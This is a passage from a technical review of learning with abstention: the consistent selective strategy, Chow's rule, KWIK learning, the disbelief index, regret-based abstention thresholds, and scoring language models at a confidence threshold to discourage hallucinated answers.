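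The star number is infinite for most classes of practical interest, including intervals. An interval rule gives label 1 between two points on a line and 0 outside them, and an interval can be short enough to contain any one chosen input and no others. Goel and colleagues consider rules with up to two intervals, where inputs from the second are very rare. Until the learner has seen an example from the second interval, it can't rule out that the next input lies there, so it abstains on almost every input outside the first interval. It also abstains on many inputs inside the first, because what looks like one interval could be two with a gap between them. A simpler method is to answer when the nearest training inputs on both sides have the same label and abstain when they differ. With two intervals, this method makes at most two mistakes, because each mistake reveals an interval or a gap that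 the learner had missed. Its expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

An infinite class can force the learner to abstain everywhere. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove this for linear classifiers, which in two dimensions divide the plane with a straight line. They place the inputs on two arcs that bulge toward each other, one for each label, with the true line running between them. For any finite training set and any new point on the right-hand arc, some line cuts off the new point while leaving all the training points on their correct sides, because the arc bulges outward between neighboring training points. Another line fits the training points without cutting off the new one, so the version space contains lines that give the new point different labels. The same is true on the left-hand arc, so the coverage is zero however many examples the learner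 has. A learner that picked one separating line instead of abstaining would soon be right almost every time.

The abstention rate depends on the distribution of inputs as well as the hypothesis class. If the inputs come from a fixed number of bell-shaped (Gaussian) clusters in $d$ dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee that the error-free learner's abstention rate falls in proportion to $(\log m)^{d^2}/m$. This goes to zero as $m$ grows, but the exponent $d^2$ makes the guarantee weak in high dimensions.

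### The two-fit test

Listing all the surviving hypotheses is impossible for an infinite class, and usually impractical for a large finite one. El-Yaniv and Wiener avoid this with a test that the learner runs on each new input $x$ as it arrives:

1. Add $x$ to the training set with the first label, and look for a hypothesis in the class that fits all the examples.
2. Do the same with the second label.
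3. If both searches succeed, abstain. If only one succeeds, give the label that fits.

If both searches succeed, they find two members of the version space that disagree on $x$, so $x$ lies in the disagreement region. Conversely, if $x$ lies in that region, the version space contains a hypothesis for each label. In the whole-number example, input 5 fits with label 0 (using $k=6$) and label 1 (using $k=4$), so the learner abstains. Input 9 fits only with label 1.

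For linear classifiers, each search checks whether a straight line, or a flat surface in higher dimensions, can separate two sets of points. Fast algorithms can do this, so the whole test takes two runs of a standard program. The search can be much harder for other classes. If a class is flexible enough to fit either label at nearly every new input, even a perfect implementation would abstain nearly everywhere.

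El-Yaniv and Wiener remark that the usual practice of thresholding soft scores does not give the best selection function. The whole-number example shows why. Suppose a learner picks the surviving rule $k=5$, which puts the boundary at 4.5, and uses distance from the boundary as its confidence. To abstain on input 7, which is 2.5 away, it would also have to abstain on inputs 2 and 3, which are no farther from the boundary, even though input 3 is a training example. If it lowers the threshold enough to answer on 3, it will also answer 1 on inputs 6 and 7, and both answers are wrong if the true rule is $k=8$. The distance depends only on the rule the learner picked, so it does not show where the surviving rules disagree.

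In two dimensions, the lines that separate two groups of points can tilt as well as shift, so the region where they disagree tends to widen away from the training data. A threshold on distance from a single line doesn't match this region because it rejects a band of constant width.

In a realizable problem, a learner can also use any existing rule for abstaining, but override it to predict wherever all the hypotheses that fit the data agree, since those predictions are certain to be right. This never makes the result worse, and El-Yaniv and Wiener report that it improved distance-based rejection for linear classifiers.

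### When errors have a finite price

So far, the predictor has not been allowed any errors. Most applications can tolerate some, and allowing even one can prevent many abstentions. In "knows what it knows" learning, where inputs may arrive in any order, Balsubramani reports that a finite class of $N$ hypotheses requires up to $N-1$ abstentions if the learner must never err, but at most about $2\sqrt{N}$ if it may err once and sees every label afterward. For 10,000 hypotheses, the maximum falls from 9,999 abstentions to about 200. The learner predicts what the majority of the surviving hypotheses predict when the minority is small enough. If the majority is wrong, the learner eliminates most of the surviving hypotheses at once.

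Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, puts a price on each error by means of a confidence threshold $t$, between 0 and 1. The learner gains 1 point for each right answer, loses $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by abstaining. If an answer is correct with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is at least zero exactly when $p\ge t$. Compared with a perfect score of 1, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses $K=1/(1-t)$ points. Dividing both by $K$ gives Chow's losses again, with a loss of 1 for an error and $c=1-t$ for abstaining.

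At $t=0$ a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so the learner loses nothing by guessing, and the score is ordinary accuracy. As $t$ approaches 1, the penalty for an error grows without limit. At $t=1$ errors are forbidden, as in Rivest and Sloan's reliable learning.

In the whole-number example, suppose that the five surviving rules are equally likely. Then the majority label has a probability of 0.8 at inputs 4 and 7, and 0.6 at inputs 5 and 6. With $t=0.5$, the learner should answer on all four. With $t=0.75$, the learner loses 3 points for an error, so the expected score from answering is $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ at inputs 4 and 7 and $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ at inputs 5 and 6. It should therefore answer only on 4 and 7. With $t=0.9$, the learner loses 9 points for an error and should abstain on all four, as the error-free strategy does.

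Those probabilities come from treating the rules as equally likely, which the data do not justify. Jiang avoids such assumptions by looking at the worst case. For each class, Jiang compares the best learner that must always answer with the best learner that may abstain. The measure for each is its expected shortfall from a perfect score under the least favorable true rule and input distribution. The ratio of the two shortfalls is the gain from abstaining.

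When $t$ is at most 1/2, abstaining brings no gain for any class. A learner with two labels can replace every abstention with a fair coin toss, which has an expected loss of $K/2$. For these values of $t$, $K$ is at most 2, so the expected loss is no more than the 1 point lost by abstaining. This matches the limit on Chow's rule, where abstaining with two labels can help only if $c$ is below 1/2.

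Above $t=1/2$, the gain is at most $K/2$, and how much of this a learner can realize depends on the class:

| Class of rules | Gain from abstaining as $K$ grows |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line; tables in which each input can have either label | Proportional to $K$ |
| Rules that copy one of many yes/no features | Proportional to $\log K$ |
| Intervals, boxes, and linear classifiers in two or more dimensions | At most a constant |

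The last two rows hold when the number of examples is large compared with $K$, and the middle row also requires enough features.

A table of unrelated facts gives the full gain. If an entry is missing from the training data, the other entries provide no information about it, and in the worst case its label is equally likely to be either value. Guessing then loses $K/2$ points on average, and abstaining loses 1. Jiang calculates that the gain for these tables is exactly 1 at $t=0.5$, 2 at $t=0.75$ and 5 at $t=0.9$. Thresholds do well instead because their disagreement region is small, so abstaining throughout it adds little to the average loss, while a wrong guess inside it loses $K$ points.

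With intervals, the disagreement region may cover nearly all inputs, but the default answer is nearly always right. A learner that abstains there gives up many correct answers to avoid a few errors. In Jiang's worst case for a default rule with many possible exceptions, each exception has a probability of about $1-t$, just high enough that answering and abstaining have the same expected loss, so the option to abstain helps little.

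A threshold is a linear classifier in one dimension. Adding a second dimension reduces the gain under the least favorable distribution from a multiple of $K$ to a constant. But when inputs fall in Gaussian clusters, the error-free learner's abstention rate goes to zero and its loss doesn't depend on $K$, so abstaining can still reduce loss substantially if errors are penalized heavily enough.

### Scoring language models at a confidence threshold

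Jiang takes the scoring rule from a proposal for testing language models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that most popular tests encourage models to make things up. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know", which corresponds to $t=0$. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

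Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The rubric might deduct 3 points for an error or, equivalently, give "I don't know" 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Either way, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The same model can then guess freely on one test and abstain more on another, much as students do when they know how an exam is graded.

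Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the stated threshold was higher, but not often enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9 points per error, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

The same experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. On the ordinary test this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the scoring stated in the question, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, abstaining makes no sense, so the model picked the better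 of its two answers instead.)

Jiang's results for two labels apply only partly to questions about a date or a name. These questions have many possible answers, and a guess can be right far less than half the time, so abstaining can be better than guessing even when $t$ is below 1/2. The table of unrelated facts is probably the closest match to such questions. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example of facts with no pattern to learn, and a model has no basis for stating such a fact if it was not in the training data.

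The consistency check resembles the consistent selective strategy because both abstain when answers differ. But the check compares two answers from one trained model, while the strategy compares the answers of every hypothesis that fits the training data. The model's two answers can agree on an error that another hypothesis that fits the data equally well would not make.

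## How can a learner tell noise from disagreement when it faces both?

Chow's rule assumes that the predictor knows the true probabilities, and the consistent selective strategy assumes that every training label is correct. Most learners have only a limited number of examples, and some of the labels are wrong or vary by chance. A label that conflicts with a hypothesis may therefore be evidence against it or may be noise. A learner may discard the true hypothesis if it rejects every hypothesis that conflicts with a label, but it can't rule out false ones if it treats every conflict as noise.

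### Knows-what-it-knows learning

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced the KWIK framework, which covers both exact and noisy observations. They designed it for reinforcement learning, where the agent's own choices affect which data it receives. An agent that avoids part of a maze gets no data about that part, so a guarantee for inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution doesn't apply. KWIK instead lets an adversary choose the inputs.

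The learner starts with a class of hypotheses $H$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The adversary picks the true hypothesis $h^*$ from the class without revealing it. These steps then repeat:

1. The adversary picks an input $x$.
2. The learner either gives a number or says "I don't know".
3. If it gives a number, the number must be within $\varepsilon$ of $h^*(x)$. A single worse answer makes the whole run a failure.
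4. If it says "I don't know", it gets an observation. In the exact case this is $h^*(x)$ itself. In the noisy case it is $h^*(x)$ plus a random error, or a 0 or 1 that comes out as 1 with probability $h^*(x)$.

KWIK requires that a run fail with probability at most $\delta$ and that the total number of times the learner says "I don't know" stay bounded, however long the run lasts. According to *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), this amounts to an infinite penalty for errors and a finite one for abstentions, apart from a difference in when the learner sees labels.

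For a finite class and exact observations, Li and colleagues use the enumeration algorithm, which applies the consistent selective strategy to one input at a time. After each abstention, the learner observes the correct answer and deletes every hypothesis that gave a different one. This removes at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so the learner abstains at most $|H|-1$ times.

One of their examples is a bar with $n$ regular customers. One customer, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict from the list of customers present whether a fight will break out. With ten customers there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm abstains at most 89 times. A learner that memorized the result for each group of customers might have to abstain 1,024 times.

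For some classes, the adversary can force all $|H|-1$ abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum show in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that this happens if, for any set of remaining hypotheses, some input makes exactly one of them disagree with the rest. The ten threshold rules of the whole-number example meet this condition. If the true rule is $k=1$, the adversary can present the inputs in order from 9 down to 1. Each label eliminates one rule, so the learner abstains nine times in a row. With random inputs, the same learner would soon abstain only rarely.

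### A path the agent never tries

A learner can't list every hypothesis in an infinite class, but it can sometimes still work out what the data determine. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repeatedly travels through a network and tries to find the lowest-cost path. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The agent isn't given the weights, which are $(1,2,0)$, but it observes the exact cost of each edge it crosses.

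On its first trip, the agent takes the shortest path. Four of the edges have the features $(1,1,1)$ and cost 3 each, and one has the features $(1,0,0)$ and costs 1, for a total of 13. A standard regression might fit the weights $(1,1,1)$, which match all five observations. These weights predict a cost of 14 for another path whose true cost is 12. The agent therefore stays on the path that costs 13. Its predictions for that path are always right, so it never discovers the mistake.

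The weights $(1,1,1)$ are only one member of the version space, which contains every vector of the form $(1,a,2-a)$. All of these vectors give an edge with features $(0,1,1)$ a cost of $a+(2-a)=2$. But the untried path has edges with features $(0,0,1)$, which cost $2-a$, and $a$ could be any number.

A KWIK learner can tell these cases apart by checking whether the new feature vector is a linear combination of those already observed. The vector $(0,1,1)$ is $(1,1,1)$ minus $(1,0,0)$, so the learner can calculate its cost by subtraction. The vector $(0,0,1)$ is not a combination of the two observed vectors, so the learner outputs "I don't know". The agent then treats the unknown edges as free for now and takes the untried path. The edges turn out to be free, which determines all three weights, and from then on the agent takes the path that costs 12.

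With $d$ features there can be at most $d$ independent vectors, so the agent takes a path that costs more than necessary at most $d$ times. This result depends on what the agent does after the learner abstains. If it avoided every edge of unknown cost, it would stay on the path that costs 13, like the agent that used regression. More trips along that path would not help, just as the million extra tank photographs from the original source would not.

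### Learning the bias of a coin

Once observations are noisy, a single one may not settle anything. The simplest case is a coin with an unknown probability $p$ of landing heads. The learner has to report $p$ to within $\varepsilon$, and each time it abstains it sees one toss. It abstains $T$ times and then reports the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to be from its expected value, shows that this is enough if

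$$T\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is $50\ln 40$, which rounds up to 185 tosses. Halving $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 raises the number to 738. If the learner could observe $p$ directly, one abstention would be enough.

Suppose the coin is fair. After 185 tosses, the learner answers 0.5 or something close to it, and never abstains again. But someone who uses Chow's rule to predict the outcome of each toss abstains every time if the penalty for abstaining is below 1/2, even if they know the coin's bias exactly. They would abstain on the blurred tank photograph for the same reason.

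The two learners behave differently because they answer different questions. The KWIK learner has to state the probability of heads, and "0.5" is the right answer for a fair coin, so its reason for abstaining is epistemic uncertainty. The person calling the tosses has to name a side and abstains because of aleatoric uncertainty.

Noise can greatly increase the number of abstentions in larger problems. In the path example, $d$ abstentions are enough when the costs are exact. When they include random errors, Li and colleagues' limit on abstentions grows as $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Balsubramani reports a much lower limit, proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, for an adversary that can't react to the learner's behavior.

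### Two hypotheses about one coin

A learner faces both noise and disagreement when its hypotheses give different probabilities. If one hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, their equally weighted average is 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. Li and colleagues' noisy union algorithm first checks whether the two probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. If they are, it answers with the midpoint, so it answers 0.5 when both hypotheses give 0.5. If they are further apart, it abstains and observes a toss.

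A single toss can't eliminate either hypothesis, because heads and tails are possible under both. The algorithm therefore adds up each hypothesis's squared errors and eventually drops the one with the larger total. For a gap of 0.8 between the hypotheses, the inequality in the proof shows that 52 tosses are enough to keep the chance of dropping the wrong one below 1 in 60. For a gap of 0.2, the same guarantee takes 819 tosses.

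Repeated answers to the same input can also show a neural network's ignorance. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two independent answers to each input, and let it use the first when predicting the second. If the model has learned that a coin is fair, seeing the first toss doesn't change its prediction. But if the coin's probability of heads could equally well be 0.1 or 0.9, a first toss of heads raises the probability that the second is heads from 0.5 to 0.82. The improvement in predicting the second answer therefore measures how much the model doesn't know about the probabilities. Johnson and colleagues found that this method worked better than existing ones on ambiguous images, artificial language and navigation with a limited view. It needs training data with two answers per input, which many datasets lack.

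### Keeping every hypothesis close to the best

Many classifiers output only labels. If the training labels are noisy, the class may contain no hypothesis that fits all the training examples, which leaves the version space empty. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, replace the version space with the set of hypotheses whose training error is close to the lowest.

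Let $\hat R(f)$ be the share of training examples that hypothesis $f$ gets wrong, and $R(f)$ its true error rate. Let $\hat f$ be the hypothesis with the lowest training error and $f^*$ the one with the lowest true error. Their low-error selective strategy keeps the set

$$G=\{f:\hat R(f)\le\hat R(\hat f)+2\sigma\}$$

It answers $\hat f(x)$ where all members of $G$ agree, and abstains elsewhere. The slack $\sigma$ allows for the difference between training error and true error:

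$$\sigma=2\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2em/d)+\ln(8/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the training errors of $f^*$ and $\hat f$ are both close enough to their true errors that

$$\hat R(f^*)\le R(f^*)+\sigma\le R(\hat f)+\sigma\le\hat R(\hat f)+2\sigma$$

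The middle step holds because no hypothesis in the class has a lower true error than $f^*$. This means $f^*$ is in $G$, so wherever $G$ is unanimous, the strategy gives the same answer as $f^*$.

This strategy guarantees agreement with $f^*$, the best hypothesis in the class, but $f^*$ can be wrong. Suppose $f^*$ is a threshold rule that generates the labels, and noise then flips 20% of them at random. With enough data, the strategy answers almost everywhere, and about one answer in five is wrong. Chow's rule with a penalty of 0.1 would abstain on every input, since no label has a probability above 0.8. If the true rule lies outside the class, $f^*$ may also make systematic errors, and the strategy will repeat them.

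The slack is large unless there are many examples. For threshold rules, which have a VC dimension of 1, $2\sigma$ is about 0.2 when $\delta=0.05$ and there are 10,000 examples, so the strategy keeps every rule whose training error is within about 20 percentage points of the lowest. With 100 examples, $2\sigma$ is greater than 1, so the strategy keeps the entire class.

Coverage also improves more slowly than with exact labels. For linear classifiers and inputs in Gaussian clusters, Wiener and El-Yaniv's upper bound on the abstention rate shrinks at best as $1/\sqrt m$, apart from logarithmic factors, instead of $1/m$. The bound also requires an assumption about the noise, which Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) remove in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* by using a tighter slack. For suitable classes, their bound has one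 part that shrinks as $1/m$ and another, roughly proportional to $R(f^*)$, that more data can't reduce.

Other results combine noise with an adversary that inserts inputs into a random stream, as in the work of Goel and colleagues. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) shows that for threshold rules, random label flips make the limits on errors and abstentions only slightly worse. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) allows arbitrary labels. For linear classifiers and some neural networks, it shows that both the errors beyond those of the best hypothesis and the abstentions on ordinary inputs grow more slowly than the number of inputs.

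### The disbelief index

To check whether all members of $G$ agree, Wiener and El-Yaniv adapt the two-fit test to noisy data. The learner first finds $\hat f$, and then finds the hypothesis $\tilde f_x$ with the lowest training error among those that give $x$ the opposite label. They call the difference the disbelief index:

$$D(x)=\hat R(\tilde f_x)-\hat R(\hat f)$$

If $D(x)\le 2\sigma$, then $\hat f$ and $\tilde f_x$ both belong to $G$ and disagree about $x$, so the strategy abstains. If $D(x)$ is larger, no hypothesis in $G$ disagrees with $\hat f$ about $x$. With exact data, this is the original test, since $D(x)$ is zero whenever both labels fit.

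Suppose the training set in the whole-number example contains each input from 0 to 10 once. Inputs 0 to 5 have label 0 and inputs 6 to 10 have label 1, except that input 2 has label 1 by mistake. None of the ten threshold rules fits all the examples. The best rule, $k=6$, fits all but input 2.

| Input | Best rule's answer | Fewest mistakes with the opposite answer | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
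| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The disbelief index is the last column divided by 11, the number of examples. No rule gives the opposite answer for inputs 0 and 10. A learner that tolerates one extra mistake keeps the rules $k=5$, 6 and 7 and abstains only on inputs 5 and 6. It answers 0 on input 2, which contradicts the training label. If it tolerates two extra mistakes, it abstains on all inputs from 2 to 7, because the wrong label keeps $k=2$ among the remaining rules.

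### Experiments with support vector machines

Finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is computationally hard when the labels are noisy. Wiener and El-Yaniv therefore approximated it with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that looks for a boundary with a wide margin, and penalized training errors heavily. To force the opposite label on a test point, they added the point to the training set with that label and gave it ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. Because the index varies a lot with the training sample, they calculated it on 11 random resamples and took the median. They broke ties by distance from the boundary.

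In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener used six medical datasets: Hypo, Pima, Hepatitis, Haberman, BUPA and Breast. In each of 500 repetitions, they drew 100 training points and 200 test points at random, except for Hepatitis, which had only 29 points left for testing. They then rejected test points in order of the disbelief index, lowest first, and compared the error at each coverage with that of the usual method, which rejects the points closest to the SVM's boundary.

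With linear boundaries, the disbelief index did better than rejection by distance on five of the six datasets, and the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on Hepatitis. On Pima, rejection by distance never brought the error below 8%, however many points it rejected, while with the disbelief index the error fell steadily to zero as rejections increased. With SVMs that allow curved boundaries, the disbelief index did significantly better on all six datasets.

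These results support using the index to rank inputs. They don't test the guarantee of agreement with $f^*$, whose slack would be too large to be useful with only 100 examples. The method is also slow, since 200 test points and 11 resamples require 2,200 forced fits per repetition.

The theory guarantees only agreement with the best hypothesis, yet the error on Pima was zero, probably because the index also responds to noise. Forcing the opposite label on one point causes many errors where the training examples are dense and nearly all have the same label, but few where the labels are mixed. Rejecting points with a low index therefore removes many noisy cases as well.

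### When to abstain and when to ask for a label

The disbelief index can be low because there is too little data near the input, or because the label is close to a coin toss, so that both answers fit about equally well however much data there is. The learner should ask for more labels in the first case and stop asking in the second.

A learner can tell noise from disagreement if its models output probabilities. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) describes a method that adds the test input to the training set with each possible label in turn, refits the model, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to the added label. The method then sums these probabilities and uses the logarithm of the sum to measure uncertainty. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses. Adding a head gives heads a probability of 51/101,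 and adding a tail does the same for tails, so the sum is about 1.01. With no tosses at all, each refit gives its own label a probability of 1, so the sum is 2. The measured uncertainty is therefore near zero for the fair coin tossed 100 times and much larger for the untossed one.

Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, build the distinction into a learner that chooses which labels to request. Each hypothesis gives the probability of one of two labels, and the learner keeps the hypotheses whose squared error on the labeled examples is close to the lowest. For each input, the lowest and highest probabilities among them form a range. Abstaining incurs a loss of $\tfrac12-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. During training, the learner abstains without requesting a label if the whole range is within $\gamma$ of 1/2. It requests a label if the range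 extends further than that and includes probabilities on both sides of 1/2, and otherwise it answers.

With $\gamma=0.1$, the ranges for three of the tank photographs might look like this:

| Photograph | Range for "Soviet" | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank in sun | 0.95 to 0.99 | Answer "Soviet" |
| Blurred beyond judgment | 0.46 to 0.53 | Abstain |
| Sharp, Soviet tank under cloud | 0.02 to 0.97 | Request a label |

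If the class contains the true probabilities, they lie within these ranges with high probability. Chow's rule would then abstain on the blurred photograph too, because neither label has a probability above 0.6. Zhu and Nowak prove that a learner can waste a large share of its label requests if it requests a label whenever it can't tell which side of 1/2 the probability is on. It would keep requesting labels for blurred photographs, although predicting either label has nearly the same expected loss.

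Their learner doesn't follow Chow's rule exactly. If the range is 0.55 to 0.70, it answers, although abstaining would have a slightly lower expected loss if the true probability were 0.55. To match Chow's rule, it would have to determine whether the probability is above or below 0.6, which can take very many labels when the probability is close to that threshold.

The learner can request labels only for inputs that turn up during training. After training, it still abstains on narrow ranges around 1/2, but on wide ranges it predicts using the best-fitting hypothesis. Zhu and Nowak's guarantee allows this because wide ranges are rare among inputs from the training distribution. If the first Soviet tank under cloud arrived after training, the learner would classify it without requesting a label.

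## Should a predictor abstain on expected error or on expected regret?

During training, Zhu and Nowak's learner abstains when labels are noisy and requests a label when hypotheses disagree. Many predictors can only answer or abstain, so they need a single number to compare with the penalty for abstaining. That number could be the expected error, which includes both noise and disagreement, or the expected regret, which leaves out the noise. When predicting the flip of a coin known to be fair, a predictor that uses expected error abstains, while one that uses expected regret answers.

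### Splitting the expected loss

Suppose a learner gives each hypothesis $\theta$ a posterior weight, which is the probability that $\theta$ is true given the training data. If the learner knew that $\theta$ was true, it would give the answer $h(x,\theta)$, which has the lowest expected loss under $\theta$. Since it doesn't know, it gives the answer $H(x)$, which has the lowest expected loss averaged over all the hypotheses. Franc and Paplham define three quantities for each input:

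$$T(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(H(x),y)]$$

$$A(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(x,\theta),y)]$$

$$E(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(H(x),y)-\ell(h(x,\theta),y)]$$

Each expectation draws a hypothesis according to its weight and then a label from the probabilities under that hypothesis. The total uncertainty $T$ is the loss the learner expects to suffer. The aleatoric part $A$ is the loss it would expect to suffer if someone first told it the true hypothesis. The difference between them is the expected regret $E$, so

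$$T(x)=A(x)+E(x)$$

The expected regret is never negative, because no answer has a lower expected loss under $\theta$ than $h(x,\theta)$.

In *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, Xu and Raginsky (2020) had already split the average loss over all inputs in this way. One part is the loss of an "omniscient" rule that knows the true hypothesis, and the rest is the excess that comes from not knowing it. They show that this excess can't grow with more data, since a learner can always ignore an extra example. For suitable models with $d$ unknown parameters and $n$ examples, it shrinks at least as fast as $d/n$ or $\sqrt{d/n}$, depending on the loss. These results apply to new inputs from the training distribution, so they don't cover the Soviet tank under cloud.

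### The rule for regret

To minimize ordinary expected loss when abstaining incurs a loss of $c$, a predictor should answer when $T(x)\le c$. This is Chow's rule with the learner's averaged probabilities in place of the true ones.

Franc and Paplham change the price of an answer. If the predictor answers, it pays its own loss minus the loss of $h(x,\theta)$, so it pays only for what a better-informed predictor would have avoided. If it abstains, it pays a fixed cost $\delta$. Their proof of the best rule has two steps:

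1. Fix the inputs on which the predictor answers. The subtracted loss doesn't depend on which answer it gives, so the best answer is still $H(x)$.
2. Let $S(x)$ be 1 if the predictor answers and 0 if it abstains. Its expected cost at $x$ is then

$$S(x)\,E(x)+(1-S(x))\,\delta$$

This quantity equals $E(x)$ if the predictor answers and $\delta$ if it abstains. If it settles ties by answering, the predictor minimizes the quantity by answering exactly when $E(x)\le\delta$. As with Chow's rule, choosing the smaller value at each input also minimizes the total.

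Adding $A(x)$ to both sides of $E(x)\le\delta$ gives $T(x)\le A(x)+\delta$. The right-hand side is the expected loss from handing the case to an expert who knows the true probabilities, where $A(x)$ is the unavoidable loss from noise and $\delta$ is the expert's fee. A threshold on regret therefore suits cases where either the predictor or an expert has to answer, while a threshold on total uncertainty suits cases where abstaining avoids the loss altogether, as when a gambler declines a bet.

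### Four cases under zero-one loss

Let $\bar p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of label $y$ averaged over the hypotheses. Under zero-one loss, the formulas become

$$T(x)=1-\max_y\bar p(y\mid x)$$

$$E(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_y p(y\mid x,\theta)\big]-\max_y\bar p(y\mid x)$$

$T$ is the probability that the learner's answer is wrong. $E$ is how much that probability would fall, on average, if the learner knew the true hypothesis.

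In the table, $c$ and $\delta$ are both 0.3. The last column shows a predictor that answers only if every hypothesis with nonzero weight has the same best answer.

| Input | $T$ | $A$ | $E$ | Threshold on $T$ | Threshold on $E$ | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
| Two exact hypotheses disagree, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
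| Two exact hypotheses disagree, weights 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | Answer | Answer | Abstain |
| Coin with heads at 0.4 or 0.8, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Abstain | Answer | Abstain |

For the fair coin, the regret rule picks a side and is wrong half the time, which is bad if the aim is to make few errors. But paying an expert to call the toss would waste money, because the expert would be wrong just as often. The unanimity rule doesn't abstain either, because with only one hypothesis left there is no disagreement.

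When two exact hypotheses have equal weight, as with the Soviet tank under cloud, all three rules abstain.

With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, both thresholds allow an answer, but whether answering is wise depends on where the weights came from. If both hypotheses are exact and fit every training example, the data change both weights by the same factor, so the 19 to 1 ratio must come from the learner's prior, the weights it started with. If the prior is wrong and the less favored hypothesis is true, the answer is certainly wrong. Requiring unanimity prevents this error, but it also makes the predictor abstain in the 95% of cases where, according to its weights, its answer would be right.

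A smaller $\delta$ makes the regret rule more cautious. At $\delta = 0.04$ it would abstain in this case too, and at $\delta = 0$ it would abstain whenever two exact hypotheses with positive weight disagreed. So the consistent selective strategy is the limit of the regret rule when labels are exact and no avoidable error is tolerated. With exact labels $A$ is zero, so thresholds on $T$ and $E$ lead to the same decisions.

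The coin in the last row involves both kinds of doubt. Its two possible biases favor different sides, so the unanimity rule abstains. Learning the true bias would raise the probability of a right answer only from 0.6 to 0.7, which isn't worth a fee of 0.3.

### How the loss function changes the regret

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that under zero-one loss, $E$ reflects only disagreement about which label is most likely. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.51 or 0.99, and the learner considers the two equally likely. "Heads" is the best prediction in both cases, so the expected regret is zero even though the learner doesn't know which probability is correct.

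Someone setting betting odds would need a loss that depends on the stated probability, such as log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. For this coin, the expected regret under log loss is about 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a similar example for a single image. The true probability of "cat" is 0.9, but the model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss but zero under zero-one loss, because the model still picks the more likely label. Anyone who sets a limit on regret therefore has to specify the loss.

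Franc and Paplham show that two common measures of epistemic uncertainty are expected regrets. Under squared loss, $E$ is the variance of the hypotheses' predictions. Under log loss, it is the mutual information between the label and the hypothesis, which is how much learning one would reveal about the other. Other researchers had introduced these measures for other reasons, and the regret rule gives a reason to use them to decide when to abstain.

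### When the noise is low where there are no data

The two thresholds can favor entirely different inputs. In Franc and Paplham's main example, the learner predicts a number $y$ from a number $x$ under squared loss. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2. The true average of $y$ is $0.5x+1$, and the noise around this line has variance

$$v(x)=0.1+0.04(x+8)^2$$

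The noise is lowest at $x=-8$, where there are practically no data. In the middle of the data, at $x=0$, its variance is 2.66.

If the penalty for abstaining is 1, a predictor that knows the true line and follows Chow's rule answers when $v(x)\le 1$. This happens when $(x+8)^2\le 22.5$, or when $x$ is between about −12.7 and −3.3. Only about 6 inputs in 10,000 fall in this range, so the predictor abstains almost every time even though it knows the true line.

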